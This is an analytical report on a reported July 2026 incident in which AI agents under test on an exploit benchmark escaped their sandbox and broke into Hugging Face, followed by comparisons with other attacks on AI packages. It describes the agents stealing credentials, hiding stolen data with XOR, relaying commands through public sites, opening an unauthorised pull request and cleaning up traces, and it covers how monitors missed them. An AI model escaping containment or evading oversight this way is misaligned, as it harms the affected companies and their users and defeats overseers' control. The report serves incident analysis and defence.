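Hugging Face could also measure *s* more directly by uploading harmless imitations of known attacks and counting how many its scanners flag. Digregorio and colleagues' test uploads did this on a small scale. A larger test would need to include altered templates, data hidden among the weights, and files that change after upload. Hugging Face would also need to repeat it whenever the scanners change. The test would still measure detection only for the kinds of attack the testers thought to include.

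## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and gained the ability to change its source code. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped from the test environment. Malspark and similar projects look for malicious files that outsiders have uploaded to Hugging Face, so their scans can't detect a break-in like this one.

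Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It followed on 27 July with *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline by Hugo Larcher, Adrien Carreira and two colleagues. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives the times of many events to the minute.

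### From a test environment to source control

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agents worked out that it might host the answers and went to steal them, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages. They then took over a code-running service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a staging machine. They uploaded specially made datasets to Hugging Face, which caused the servers that processed them first to leak their secrets and later to run the agents' commands. The agents used stolen credentials to move into several internal server clusters,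 join Hugging Face's private network and reach its source control. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the attackers' actions, according to the animated replay it published beside the timeline, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. The first action took place at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. A summary of the timeline by noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, lists 3,779 actions on the 9th, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

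Many of the 17,600 actions took place outside Hugging Face. The part of the attack inside the company's system lasted two and a half days. This is consistent with OpenAI's records, which put the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last action. The 4,914 actions of 9 and 10 July therefore came before the first known leak. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) wrongly reported that an agent spent the two and a half days in the system before carrying out the 17,600 actions.

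The table lists the main events after that leak. The times for the cluster access and the last action come from noze's summary, and the other times come from OpenAI's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A dataset server discloses its settings, including secrets | 0 |
| 05:04 | An agent posts Hugging Face credentials where other agents can read them | 26 minutes |
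| 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a dataset server | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| 22:43 | A stolen credential gives administrator access to several clusters | 18 hours 5 minutes |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download source code through the private network | 44 hours 12 minutes |
| 14:14 | Last recovered action, after the security team cut network access | 57 hours 36 minutes |

### Two accounts of detection

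In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face credited its own AI with finding the attack. A language model separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security alerts, and a correlation between several signals "flagged the compromise".

The timeline published eleven days later is less favorable. According to noze, several layers of the security system had raised signals, including the software that monitors running programs and the system that collects security logs. But neither people nor automated systems raised the severity of these alerts as they should have, so nobody connected the signals while the attack was under way.

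The accounts are compatible if the correlation happened late. Some correlation must have happened before the intrusion ended, because the agents were still active when the security team cut them off. The disclosure's list of repairs is some evidence of a delay. It includes a change that makes a serious signal page a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which would have been unnecessary if the old system had already done that on a Saturday.

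Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary gives the time of the first alert or of the first human response, so the exact interval between them is unknown. It could have been as long as 57 and a half hours if the first leak set off an alert, or up to 46 hours if the first alert came when an agent ran a command at 16:07 the same day. It could have been much shorter if nothing raised an alert until Monday morning. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates both the detection and the response to "earlier this week", so Monday is the most likely day for the response.

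The dwell time of less than 58 hours was short compared with the eight months that the two malicious models found by ReversingLabs went unnoticed, but it was long enough for the agents to reach the source code. A responder who woke within minutes of the first leak and shut down the dataset servers within an hour would have stopped the agents about ten hours before they ran a command. But an agent had posted the first credentials after 26 minutes, so the responder would probably also have had to cancel those.

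The individual signals understandably looked minor, because the agents never set up a server of their own and instead passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public websites. These included text-sharing sites, more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests, and public datasets on Hugging Face. noze points out that an alarm based on a website's reputation wouldn't react to any of these.

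According to OpenAI, one of the agents' control programs read its orders from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds. The destination was normal for a server whose job is to read Hugging Face datasets, but 17,280 reads a day from a single server was more unusual. A rule that counted repeated reads of the same small file might have caught it.

The incident is one of the few published cases in which a language model that sorts security alerts helped find a real attack. But this is a single success, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no count of false alarms or of attacks the system had missed. The error rates therefore remain as uncertain as they were after Ali and Case's laboratory trial with GPT-5.5.

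### What OpenAI's records showed earlier

OpenAI had warnings well before the agents reached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's own report shows that it missed several signs and failed to act on others. The table lists the main signs from that report.

| Date | What the records showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
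| 26 May | Agents reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a small web application there | An internal team saw some of the disallowed internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages; on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
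| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and responders found an unauthorised account and signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took it offline and rebuilt it; security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

The June alert came two weeks before the first leak at Hugging Face. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly identified the agents and how they were communicating. The failure was the decision to let the test continue, so a more sensitive detector would have made no difference. Hugging Face had a similar problem with its severity ratings two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner, and says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the significance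 of the messages between agents.

The July repair closed the known routes out of the test environment, but the agents found another. They were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online.

Hugging Face would also have had records from 26 May, when the agents created a repository and two web applications on its platform. The agents used real users' tokens, so these records would have looked like ordinary activity. OpenAI has no evidence that the May events were connected to the July attack, which arose from different work.

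OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence but did not connect it until 20 July, nine days after the first leak. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the incident affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account on the outside service, which connected the two investigations.

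### Reconstructing the attack

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by combining its own logs with a log of the agents' commands, recovered from the staging machine. The command log showed what the agents tried to do, and the platform's logs could show what happened as a result. Neither is enough alone, because a command may fail, and a strange event in a server's log may have nothing to do with the attack.

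The attackers' log was also outside Hugging Face, so an agent that controlled one of the company's clusters couldn't edit it from there. However, the agents fully controlled the container they used as a staging machine, so any log stored inside it is less trustworthy than one kept by the hosting company.

Much of the stolen material in the logs was unreadable because the agents had compressed it, split it into chunks and scrambled it with XOR, which combines each bit of the data with a bit of a key. Applying the same key again restores the original. Hugging Face's tokens begin with "hf", which the eight-bit key 01010101, for example, would turn into "=3". A program searching the logs for "hf" would then miss the token.

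noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. The investigators recovered the rest by reproducing the agents' key, which was in the agents' own logs, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). A company that cancelled only the secrets found by a plain search would have left the attackers with the other three quarters. Even the larger total includes only the secrets that the investigators could decode, so Hugging Face was sensible to replace others as a precaution.

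The 17,613 actions were too many to read quickly by hand, so Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safety systems blocked many requests, because asking a model to explain an attacker's command looks much like asking for help with an attack.

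The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. According to Hugging Face, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The disclosure doesn't report how often GLM-5.2 made mistakes. Decoding is easy to verify, since a wrong key normally produces nonsense, but a model's classification of some activity as a decoy is much harder to check. A mistake there could lead investigators to ignore real damage.

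Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. The water company could do this cheaply by adding a few staged attacks to a month of its job logs and checking which attacks a downloadable model finds.

### Did the agents alter anything?

An intruder who can change Hugging Face's source code could, in principle, reach everyone who installs its software. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said its container images and published packages were clean. According to noze's summary, the later timeline confirmed that the agents had write access to source control, but the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated jobs. The table shows what each finding depends on.

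| Finding | Record that supports it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised changes to source code | Version history and the records of source control | Records of deleted branches survived, and reviewers could recognise changes made under a stolen identity |
| Published images and packages are unchanged | Digests that match the expected ones | The expected digests came from before the attack, or from somewhere the agents couldn't reach |
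| Public models, datasets and Spaces are unaffected | Probably each repository's version history | Changes made with a user's stolen token stood out |
| Nobody changed the dataset server's internal database | Hugging Face's investigation, which found that agents had read it but not written to it | The logs covered every way of writing to it |

OpenAI's report seems to conflict with the first finding. It describes agents modifying a private source repository on 13 July, opening a draft pull request and causing an automated job to contact an outside address. Someone then closed the request and deleted the branch, and the change never reached a release. noze also mentions a pull request that the agents opened to test the build system.

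On GitHub, a pull request needs a branch with at least one commit that the main code lacks. An unauthorised commit and branch must therefore have existed for a while, so the review's finding can't be literally true of the whole incident. Hugging Face may have meant that no unauthorised commits or branches remained afterwards, or that none entered the code it publishes. OpenAI's account supports the narrower claim that nobody merged the change.

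Checking that claim depends partly on GitHub's log of pushes, which keeps entries for seven days. Entries from 13 July would have been lost on 20 July, a week before the timeline came out, unless Hugging Face had streamed or exported them. The automated job also matters because such jobs often hold tokens for publishing software.

A matching digest is good evidence that a package Hugging Face published before 11 July has not been altered, provided the recorded digest was kept out of the agents' reach. It is weaker evidence for anything built that weekend, because a package built from altered source would also match its recorded digest. Rebuilding the package from reviewed source code on a clean machine would show whether it had been altered, if the build gives the same result every time.

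The evidence is weakest for the millions of public repositories on the hub. By 10 July the agents had 14 working user tokens with write permission. They later stole a key for creating new identity tokens, and OpenAI confirms that they used a forged token to download a private file from a user's account. Reviewers can't find commits made with such tokens by looking for unfamiliar names. They could compare commits with the agents' command log, but the owner is usually the best judge of a suspicious commit. Hugging Face's advice that users replace their tokens and review recent account activity is therefore a necessary part of the audit.

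OpenAI also describes an agent that "repurposed" a public dataset repository to store stolen data, but doesn't say who owned it. If it belonged to an uninvolved user, the statement that public datasets were unaffected is slightly inaccurate.

Other people could also have used the stolen credentials. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a threat-intelligence team, describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The team listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 without logging in. The objects included a credential for Hugging Face's cloud account that stayed valid for three or four hours after an agent posted it, and a database password with no expiry date.

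The agents' command log couldn't show what any second intruder did with these credentials, though the article doesn't claim that anyone else took them. To rule out a second intruder, Hugging Face would need its own complete logs for every service the credentials could open, covering the whole period until it cancelled them.

The records of the agents' actions are probably incomplete too. Hugging Face describes the 17,600 actions as those it could recover, and the agents spent part of the last day cleaning up after themselves. The 16 July disclosure mentions "tens of thousands" of automated actions but a log of just over 17,000 events. This may only be loose wording, or a substantial share of the actions may be missing.

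### Who has checked the findings

Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but Dubach found no public report from them by 16 August (*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). In an update to its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) said the security company CrowdStrike was helping it validate its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks. OpenAI's later report also mentions CrowdStrike's help but includes no separate CrowdStrike report on Hugging Face's source code or packages.

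The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page independent analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their report concentrates on how the agents worked together rather than on whether Hugging Face's software is intact.

OpenAI's report is the most useful outside evidence because it draws on logs that Hugging Face didn't control. It confirms the main stages of the attack and reports finding no merged change or altered release. OpenAI has its own reasons to understate the damage, but it disclosed the draft pull request, which makes both companies look worse. The threat-intelligence team's files independently confirm part of the story, though their timestamps cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

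The agents' apparent aim also makes sabotage less likely. Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The threat-intelligence team is less comfortable with this explanation because the tools it found went far beyond what a search for test answers would need. The team also found a change to a container image and couldn't determine its purpose. The change may be one of the image changes OpenAI describes on another company's platform, but the article doesn't identify the image.

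Hugging Face's published software was probably unaltered, since the digests, the source-code review and OpenAI's records all support this conclusion. For individual models and datasets on the hub, the finding is better read as meaning only that no evidence of alteration has emerged so far.

Users can improve on that for the files they depend on. The water company's job log contains the base model's digest from every build. If a copy downloaded after 13 July has the same digest as one downloaded before 9 July, nobody altered the model in between.

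### Changes to monitoring afterwards

Besides adding the new paging system, Hugging Face closed the two routes through its dataset servers, rebuilt the compromised machines and put stricter controls on what can run in its clusters. *Ordinary Weaknesses, Machine-Speed Consequences* (Hall, 2026) also lists separate credentials for each cluster and alerts for the kind of behaviour seen in the attack. Hall considers the repairs entirely conventional. Separate credentials may help most, because a single shared credential had given access to several clusters at 22:43 on the Saturday.

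OpenAI now monitors the models' written reasoning in more of its training and testing. It checks for signs of cheating, data theft and attempts to get around security controls, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That claim is plausible but hard to evaluate, because the developers knew what the attack looked like when they tested the monitor against it, and the report gives no false alarm rate. Even a 0.01 per cent false alarm rate for the most severe alert would wake somebody 100 times over a million test runs.

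A second new rule, which deals more directly with what went wrong in June, is that OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders who traced the network scan to ExploitGym on 27 June would have had to stop the test, because they knew the alert was real. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

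OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that no legitimate program has reason to touch. They suit this kind of intruder because they produce few false alarms and don't require anyone to recognise a new method of attack. The agents at Hugging Face collected every credential they could find and tested many of them. At 21:06 on the Saturday, they confirmed that a stolen token for the company's messaging service worked. If they had tried a planted fake token at that point, it could have raised an alarm immediately, about 41 hours before the last recorded action.

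## Other attacks on AI packages and repositories, and how they were found

OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face to reach its source code. In several other attacks on AI developers, the attacker only had to publish something under a stolen identity, a borrowed name or a new account. These cases are easier to compare by asking what the attacker altered, which record showed it, who noticed, how long that took, and what couldn't be determined from the logs.

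### Ultralytics and its valid attestations

Ultralytics publishes the YOLO image-recognition models and a Python package for running them. Developers install the package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. In December 2024, an attacker inserted a cryptocurrency miner into four versions of the package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) shows how investigators used public logs to reconstruct the attack.

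Ultralytics normally used trusted publishing to release its package from a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. The job also published a signed attestation linking the package to the repository and workflow that produced it, and Sigstore's public log recorded the signature.

Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, from 4 and 5 December, had these attestations, so the attacker had not uploaded them with a stolen PyPI token. The malicious code must have been in the source repository or entered during the build. Investigators later found that the attacker had targeted the build cache, a store of files that GitHub Actions keeps between jobs to save time.

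Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 appeared on 7 December without attestations or any activity in the source repository to explain them. The attacker had uploaded them with an unrevoked PyPI token that the workflow could still read. PyPI suspects the token was left over from before the project switched to trusted publishing.

Some other accounts of the attack confuse the two routes. A summary of a post by Thoemmes for the security company Snyk says the attacker bypassed GitHub Actions to release 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) seems to attribute all four versions to the compromised workflow. The attestations are better evidence than either account because the build service created them at the time.

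The attestations on Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were also accurate. The project's own workflow had published those files, but the attestations did not cover the contents of the cache. A user who checked them would have got a valid result even though the package delivered a cryptocurrency miner. PyPI expects attacks like this to become less effective once installers record which provenance a package should have. That would have stopped 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had no attestations, but not 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which came from the project's own workflow.

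The miner's side effects gave the first warning. According to the summary of Thoemmes's post, Google Colab, a service for running Python code on Google's machines, automatically detected suspicious activity within hours. Users noticed unusual processor use, and package maintainers found differences between the PyPI releases and the GitHub repository. This comparison could have exposed all four versions, regardless of their attestations.

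Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 was available for about twelve and a half hours. The same pipeline published 8.3.42 three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed, so removing the first package had evidently not cleaned the build process. Version 8.3.42 stayed up for an hour. Version 8.3.45 appeared at 01:41 UTC on a Saturday and stayed up for about eight hours.

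PyPI's logs couldn't show how many computers ran the miner. Schulz and colleagues looked for evidence in data from webhooks the attacker had set up, but they describe the number of victims only as potentially substantial.

### LiteLLM and the missing GitHub release

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai article, reports that it is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords, access keys and other secrets from the computers that installed them.

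LiteLLM's maintainers confirm in *Security Update* (2026) that both versions were malicious. They say initial evidence suggests that the attacker bypassed the official release process and uploaded them directly to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, give the likely cause in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). The company's build pipeline used Trivy, a scanner for known software vulnerabilities, without specifying a version, so it fetched a compromised one. Trivy ran in the same environment as the release jobs and could read the long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI.

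LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. Its earlier legitimate releases presumably had no attestations, so a missing attestation wouldn't have looked suspicious the way it did for Ultralytics. The evidence was instead on GitHub, which had no tag or release matching version 1.82.8.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how one of the company's engineers found the malware. A plugin in a coding tool had installed LiteLLM without the engineer choosing it. Whenever Python started, the malware ran and launched another copy of Python, which ran the malware again. The growing number of processes crashed the machine. FutureSearch considers this runaway launching a bug in the malware. The company was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

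Trend Micro argues that a more competent attacker would have escaped notice and would still be stealing secrets. The crash clearly sped up the discovery, but the rest is speculation. Security researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages, and anyone who compared the new versions with the code on GitHub could have seen that something was wrong. We can't tell from this case whether a better-written attack would have lasted a day or a year.

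The published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and the quarantine stopped further installations at 2 hours 32 minutes. NHS Digital gives times 2 hours 59 minutes apart. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI ran the quarantine. The maintainers' figure would mean PyPI acted before anyone had reported the problem.

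The difference matters to users who want to know whether they installed a bad version. The maintainers published two scripts from a community member that search a company's build logs for the two version numbers. By default, the scripts cover jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. Even if PyPI counted from the earlier upload, at 10:39, the quarantine came at about 13:11, so a company that kept the default would miss any job that started in the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. The scripts would also miss a job that installed LiteLLM without printing the version, because they search only the printed output.

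The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, and PyPI infers from this that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. This is better evidence of what running systems do than Hinds and Kammel's survey of public code, though it concerns a package rather than models. Some of the downloads may have come from automated scanners, and the download count doesn't show how many computers lost secrets. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it fixes the versions of its packages.

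FutureSearch reports that hundreds of bots spammed the public GitHub issue about the attack, and that the project owner's account closed it as "not planned". The security company Integrity360 attributes both actions to the attackers, who it says had taken over maintainers' accounts. The attackers couldn't close the 13 reports that PyPI received through its own malware-reporting feature.

The maintainers say the GitHub repository was not compromised. This needed checking because an account that can close an issue may also be able to change code. They compared earlier packages with the corresponding commits, and the security firm Veria Labs reviewed their findings. The maintainers say they audited every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, but their published list of PyPI packages covers only 20 versions, going back to 1.81.3, so someone with an older PyPI version can't rely on it. The maintainers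 were still working with Mandiant, Google's incident-response team, to confirm that the compromised Trivy was the source of the attack.

### torchtriton, a package with a borrowed name

An attacker can sometimes use a trusted name without stealing any credentials. In 2022, nightly test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton. PyTorch distributed torchtriton from its own server and hadn't reserved the name on PyPI, so somebody else registered it there and uploaded a malicious package. PyTorch explained that pip, Python's standard installer, gave the PyPI package precedence over the official one.

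The attacker changed nothing in PyTorch's source code or on its server, so every version history and digest there looked normal. The evidence was on PyPI, where a package had appeared that PyTorch hadn't uploaded. A lock file, which lists the approved digest of every package in a build, would have blocked the substitution because the malicious package's digest differed from the genuine one's.

PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December. It told anyone who had installed a nightly version on Linux with pip since 25 December to uninstall it, so the malicious copy had been reaching users for about five days. It is unclear who first noticed. SecurityWeek reports that PyTorch renamed its package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

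According to Wiz (2022), the malicious program collected files and information about the computer and sent them out through encrypted DNS queries. Its creator later claimed that they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. A DNS log could show that data had left and roughly how much, and an investigator who recovered the encryption key could also read it. But no log on a victim's machine could show what the creator did with the data afterwards, including whether they deleted it.

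### XZ Utils and the slow logins

The XZ Utils case shows that an audit of commits may reveal little when the attacker is a trusted maintainer. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, not an AI package. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the two backdoored releases came out in late February and on 9 March 2024. On 29 March, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the backdoor could affect the program that handles remote logins.

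Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, had been investigating why logins on his systems were using a lot of processor time and why a tool that checks how programs use memory was reporting errors. In his test, a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files that a reviewer couldn't read. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, which many users download instead of the repository. Someone reading the commits could at most have noticed that none of the project's tests used the new files. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script.

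Signatures wouldn't have helped either. Later in the same mailing-list discussion, Liguori (2024) pointed out in *Re* that the attacker evidently had the project's signing key and could have altered older archives too. The records also weren't enough to prove whether the maintainer was the attacker or someone had taken over the maintainer's computer. Freund thought a takeover was less likely because the maintainer had worked on the files for several weeks and had discussed supposed fixes on mailing lists.

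### Waiting before installing a new version

PyPI now recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes an installer ignore packages published in the past few days. With a three-day cooldown, the water company would have avoided all the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM whose removal times are known. It would also have avoided a bad version of telnyx, a telephone package that Datadog Security Labs links to the same campaign as LiteLLM.

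PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx after trusted reporters flagged it. The quarantine still took 3 hours 42 minutes from upload, over an hour longer than for LiteLLM, because an automatic quarantine starts only after enough people have reported the package.

A three-day cooldown would have protected PyTorch users for only part of the five days, and it wouldn't have helped with XZ Utils, whose backdoor took about a month to discover. Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises teams to combine them with a scanner that identifies urgent updates.

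A cooldown works only if somebody examines the new version while everyone else waits. If FutureSearch had waited three days, its machine wouldn't have crashed on 24 March. Researchers' scans could still have found the malware, but fewer people would have come across the attack by accident.

### Fake models on Hugging Face

The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 copied a release called Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer found that the copy's description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to run an included program. On Windows, running the program installed malware that stole browser passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets.

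The program had a function named as if it checked file digests, but it fetched the attacker's commands from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change what the program did without adding a revision to the repository. An auditor who read the version history would have seen the program but not the commands it received.

HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May, when it was less than a day old, and Hugging Face removed it. By then it ranked first among the hub's trending repositories. HiddenLayer examined the names of the 667 accounts that had liked it, and all but ten followed one of two patterns. In 504 cases the name consisted of a first name, a surname and three digits, and in 153 it consisted of an adjective, a noun and four digits.

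This is strong evidence that the attacker faked most of the likes, but only indirect evidence about the downloads, because Hugging Face doesn't publish who made them. HiddenLayer's conclusion that the download count was inflated is very plausible, though nobody outside Hugging Face can work out how many of the 244,000 displayed downloads were real. The number of people who ran the program is even less certain.

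HiddenLayer found another uploader through the suspicious accounts, some of which followed it. On 24 April, this uploader had published six repositories with a nearly identical malicious program that fetched commands from the same address. These repositories had been online for 13 days before the Privacy Filter copy was found. Searching the hub for that address might have linked all seven repositories without any information about likes.

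In November 2026, the security company JFrog reported a campaign in which an AI agent seems to have done most of the work. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source program that uses language models to carry out cyberattacks. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November, a new account uploaded a supposed Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. The program saved the stolen data as a new file in a Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the AI agent that had built the program tested it on its own machine, which published the agent's own secrets, including an API key, a database password and its list of tasks. The resulting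 file is an unusually complete record of an attacker's work, and JFrog could identify the agent from it.

The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how software would load them. Five hours after publishing the fake Llama model, it published another model under a new user name. This model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Pickle scanners had nothing to examine because the malicious code was in ordinary Python files, which would run if a user chose to trust the repository's code. The new user name could also have misled a monitor that tracked names, but the account's internal identifier stayed the same.

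Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data from real victims where the program was supposed to save it. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a repository's owner can delete files and rewrite its history. The records also didn't show who was directing the agent.

ThreatRoundup recommends letting machines that load models read from Hugging Face but not write to it. This rule would also give the water company a useful alert, because its serving machine has no reason to upload anything. An attempted upload would be suspicious even if the model had passed every scan. The rule wouldn't suit the build pipeline, which legitimately uploads new weights.

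### Secrets that someone may have read

Users of Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted web applications, can store secrets such as access tokens for other services. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure*, which BTW Media dates to 31 May 2024, says the company's team had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week and suspected that the intruder could have read some of the secrets. Hugging Face didn't report that the intruder had altered anything.

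In its disclosure, Hugging Face didn't say which record revealed the access, when the access began or how many secrets were involved. TechTarget headlined its report *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. Hugging Face revoked some tokens and advised users to replace any others, which is sensible when a company can't tell exactly what an intruder has read.

As one of its repairs, Hugging Face removed organisation-wide tokens, which it said made actions easier to trace and audit. This suggests a weakness in the earlier records. If ten people share a token, an investigator can tell from the log that someone used it, but not which of the ten it was or whether it was a thief. If each person has a separate token, the investigator can at least ask its owner whether they recognise the action.

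To find such a theft, the water company would have had to look for unfamiliar use of the stolen tokens in the logs of the services the tokens gave access to. Those logs might also have shown nothing if the thief had waited to use them until the company stopped looking.

### What a list of discovered attacks can't show

This list includes only attacks that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share of attacks monitoring catches or whether defenders usually notice attacks within hours or days.

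The same published cases could be consistent with very different detection rates. Suppose attackers carry out 20 noisy attacks, which crash machines or slow them down, and 80 quiet ones. If victims notice all the noisy attacks and defenders notice four of the quiet ones, the public would know of 24 attacks, and the detection rate would be 24 per cent. If there had been only five quiet attacks and defenders had noticed four, the public would still know of 24, but the detection rate would be 96 per cent.

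The dwell times are also biased, because a list compiled in 2026 can't include an attack that began in 2025 and takes three years to discover. The typical dwell time of all attacks is therefore probably longer than that of the published ones, but we can't tell from these cases how much longer.

Some attacks may disappear before anyone looks for them. The fake game-cheat pages JFrog found in late November came in several waves. TechRadar reports that JFrog learned of one earlier wave only because a page on Hugging Face still linked to a repository that no longer existed. The five models Düzgün found were still online when he searched for them.

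The list could also make internal monitoring look less effective than it is. Side effects on users' machines helped to expose the Ultralytics, LiteLLM and XZ Utils attacks, and outside security companies found the fake models, but a company whose own alert stops a bad package before anyone installs it may never publish the incident.

The table lists the cases by date and includes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face for comparison.

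| Case | What the attacker altered | Record that showed it | Who noticed | After how long | What the logs couldn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Nothing at PyTorch; the attacker registered the same name on PyPI | A package on PyPI that PyTorch hadn't uploaded | Unclear; PyTorch announced it | About five days | Whether the uploader deleted the stolen data |
| XZ Utils, March 2024 | Test files in the repository and a script in the release archives | Differences between the archives and the repository | Freund, through slow logins and memory errors | About a month | Whether the maintainer or an intruder did it |
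| Spaces secrets, May 2024 | Nothing reported; the intruder may have read secrets | Not disclosed | Hugging Face's own team | Unknown | Which secrets the intruder read |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | The build cache, then releases uploaded with an old token | Attestations, Sigstore's log and the source repository | Google Colab's abuse detection, and users who saw high processor use | Within hours; the first bad version stayed up for about 12.5 hours | How many computers ran the miner |
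| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Two releases on PyPI | No matching release on GitHub | FutureSearch, after a machine crashed | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report | How many of the 119,000 downloads led to stolen secrets |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Nothing of OpenAI's; the attacker published an imitation | The program in the repository | HiddenLayer | Less than a day; 13 days for six related repositories | How many downloads were real, and how many people ran the program |
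| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | A private source repository, briefly; no known change to published files | Security alerts, and later the agents' command log | Hugging Face's security team | Less than 58 hours after the first leak | Whether anyone altered public repositories with stolen user tokens |
| AI-run campaign, November 2026 | Nothing existing; the agent published fake models | The agent's own secrets in a Hugging Face repository | JFrog | The same day | Who directed the agent, and whether there were any victims |
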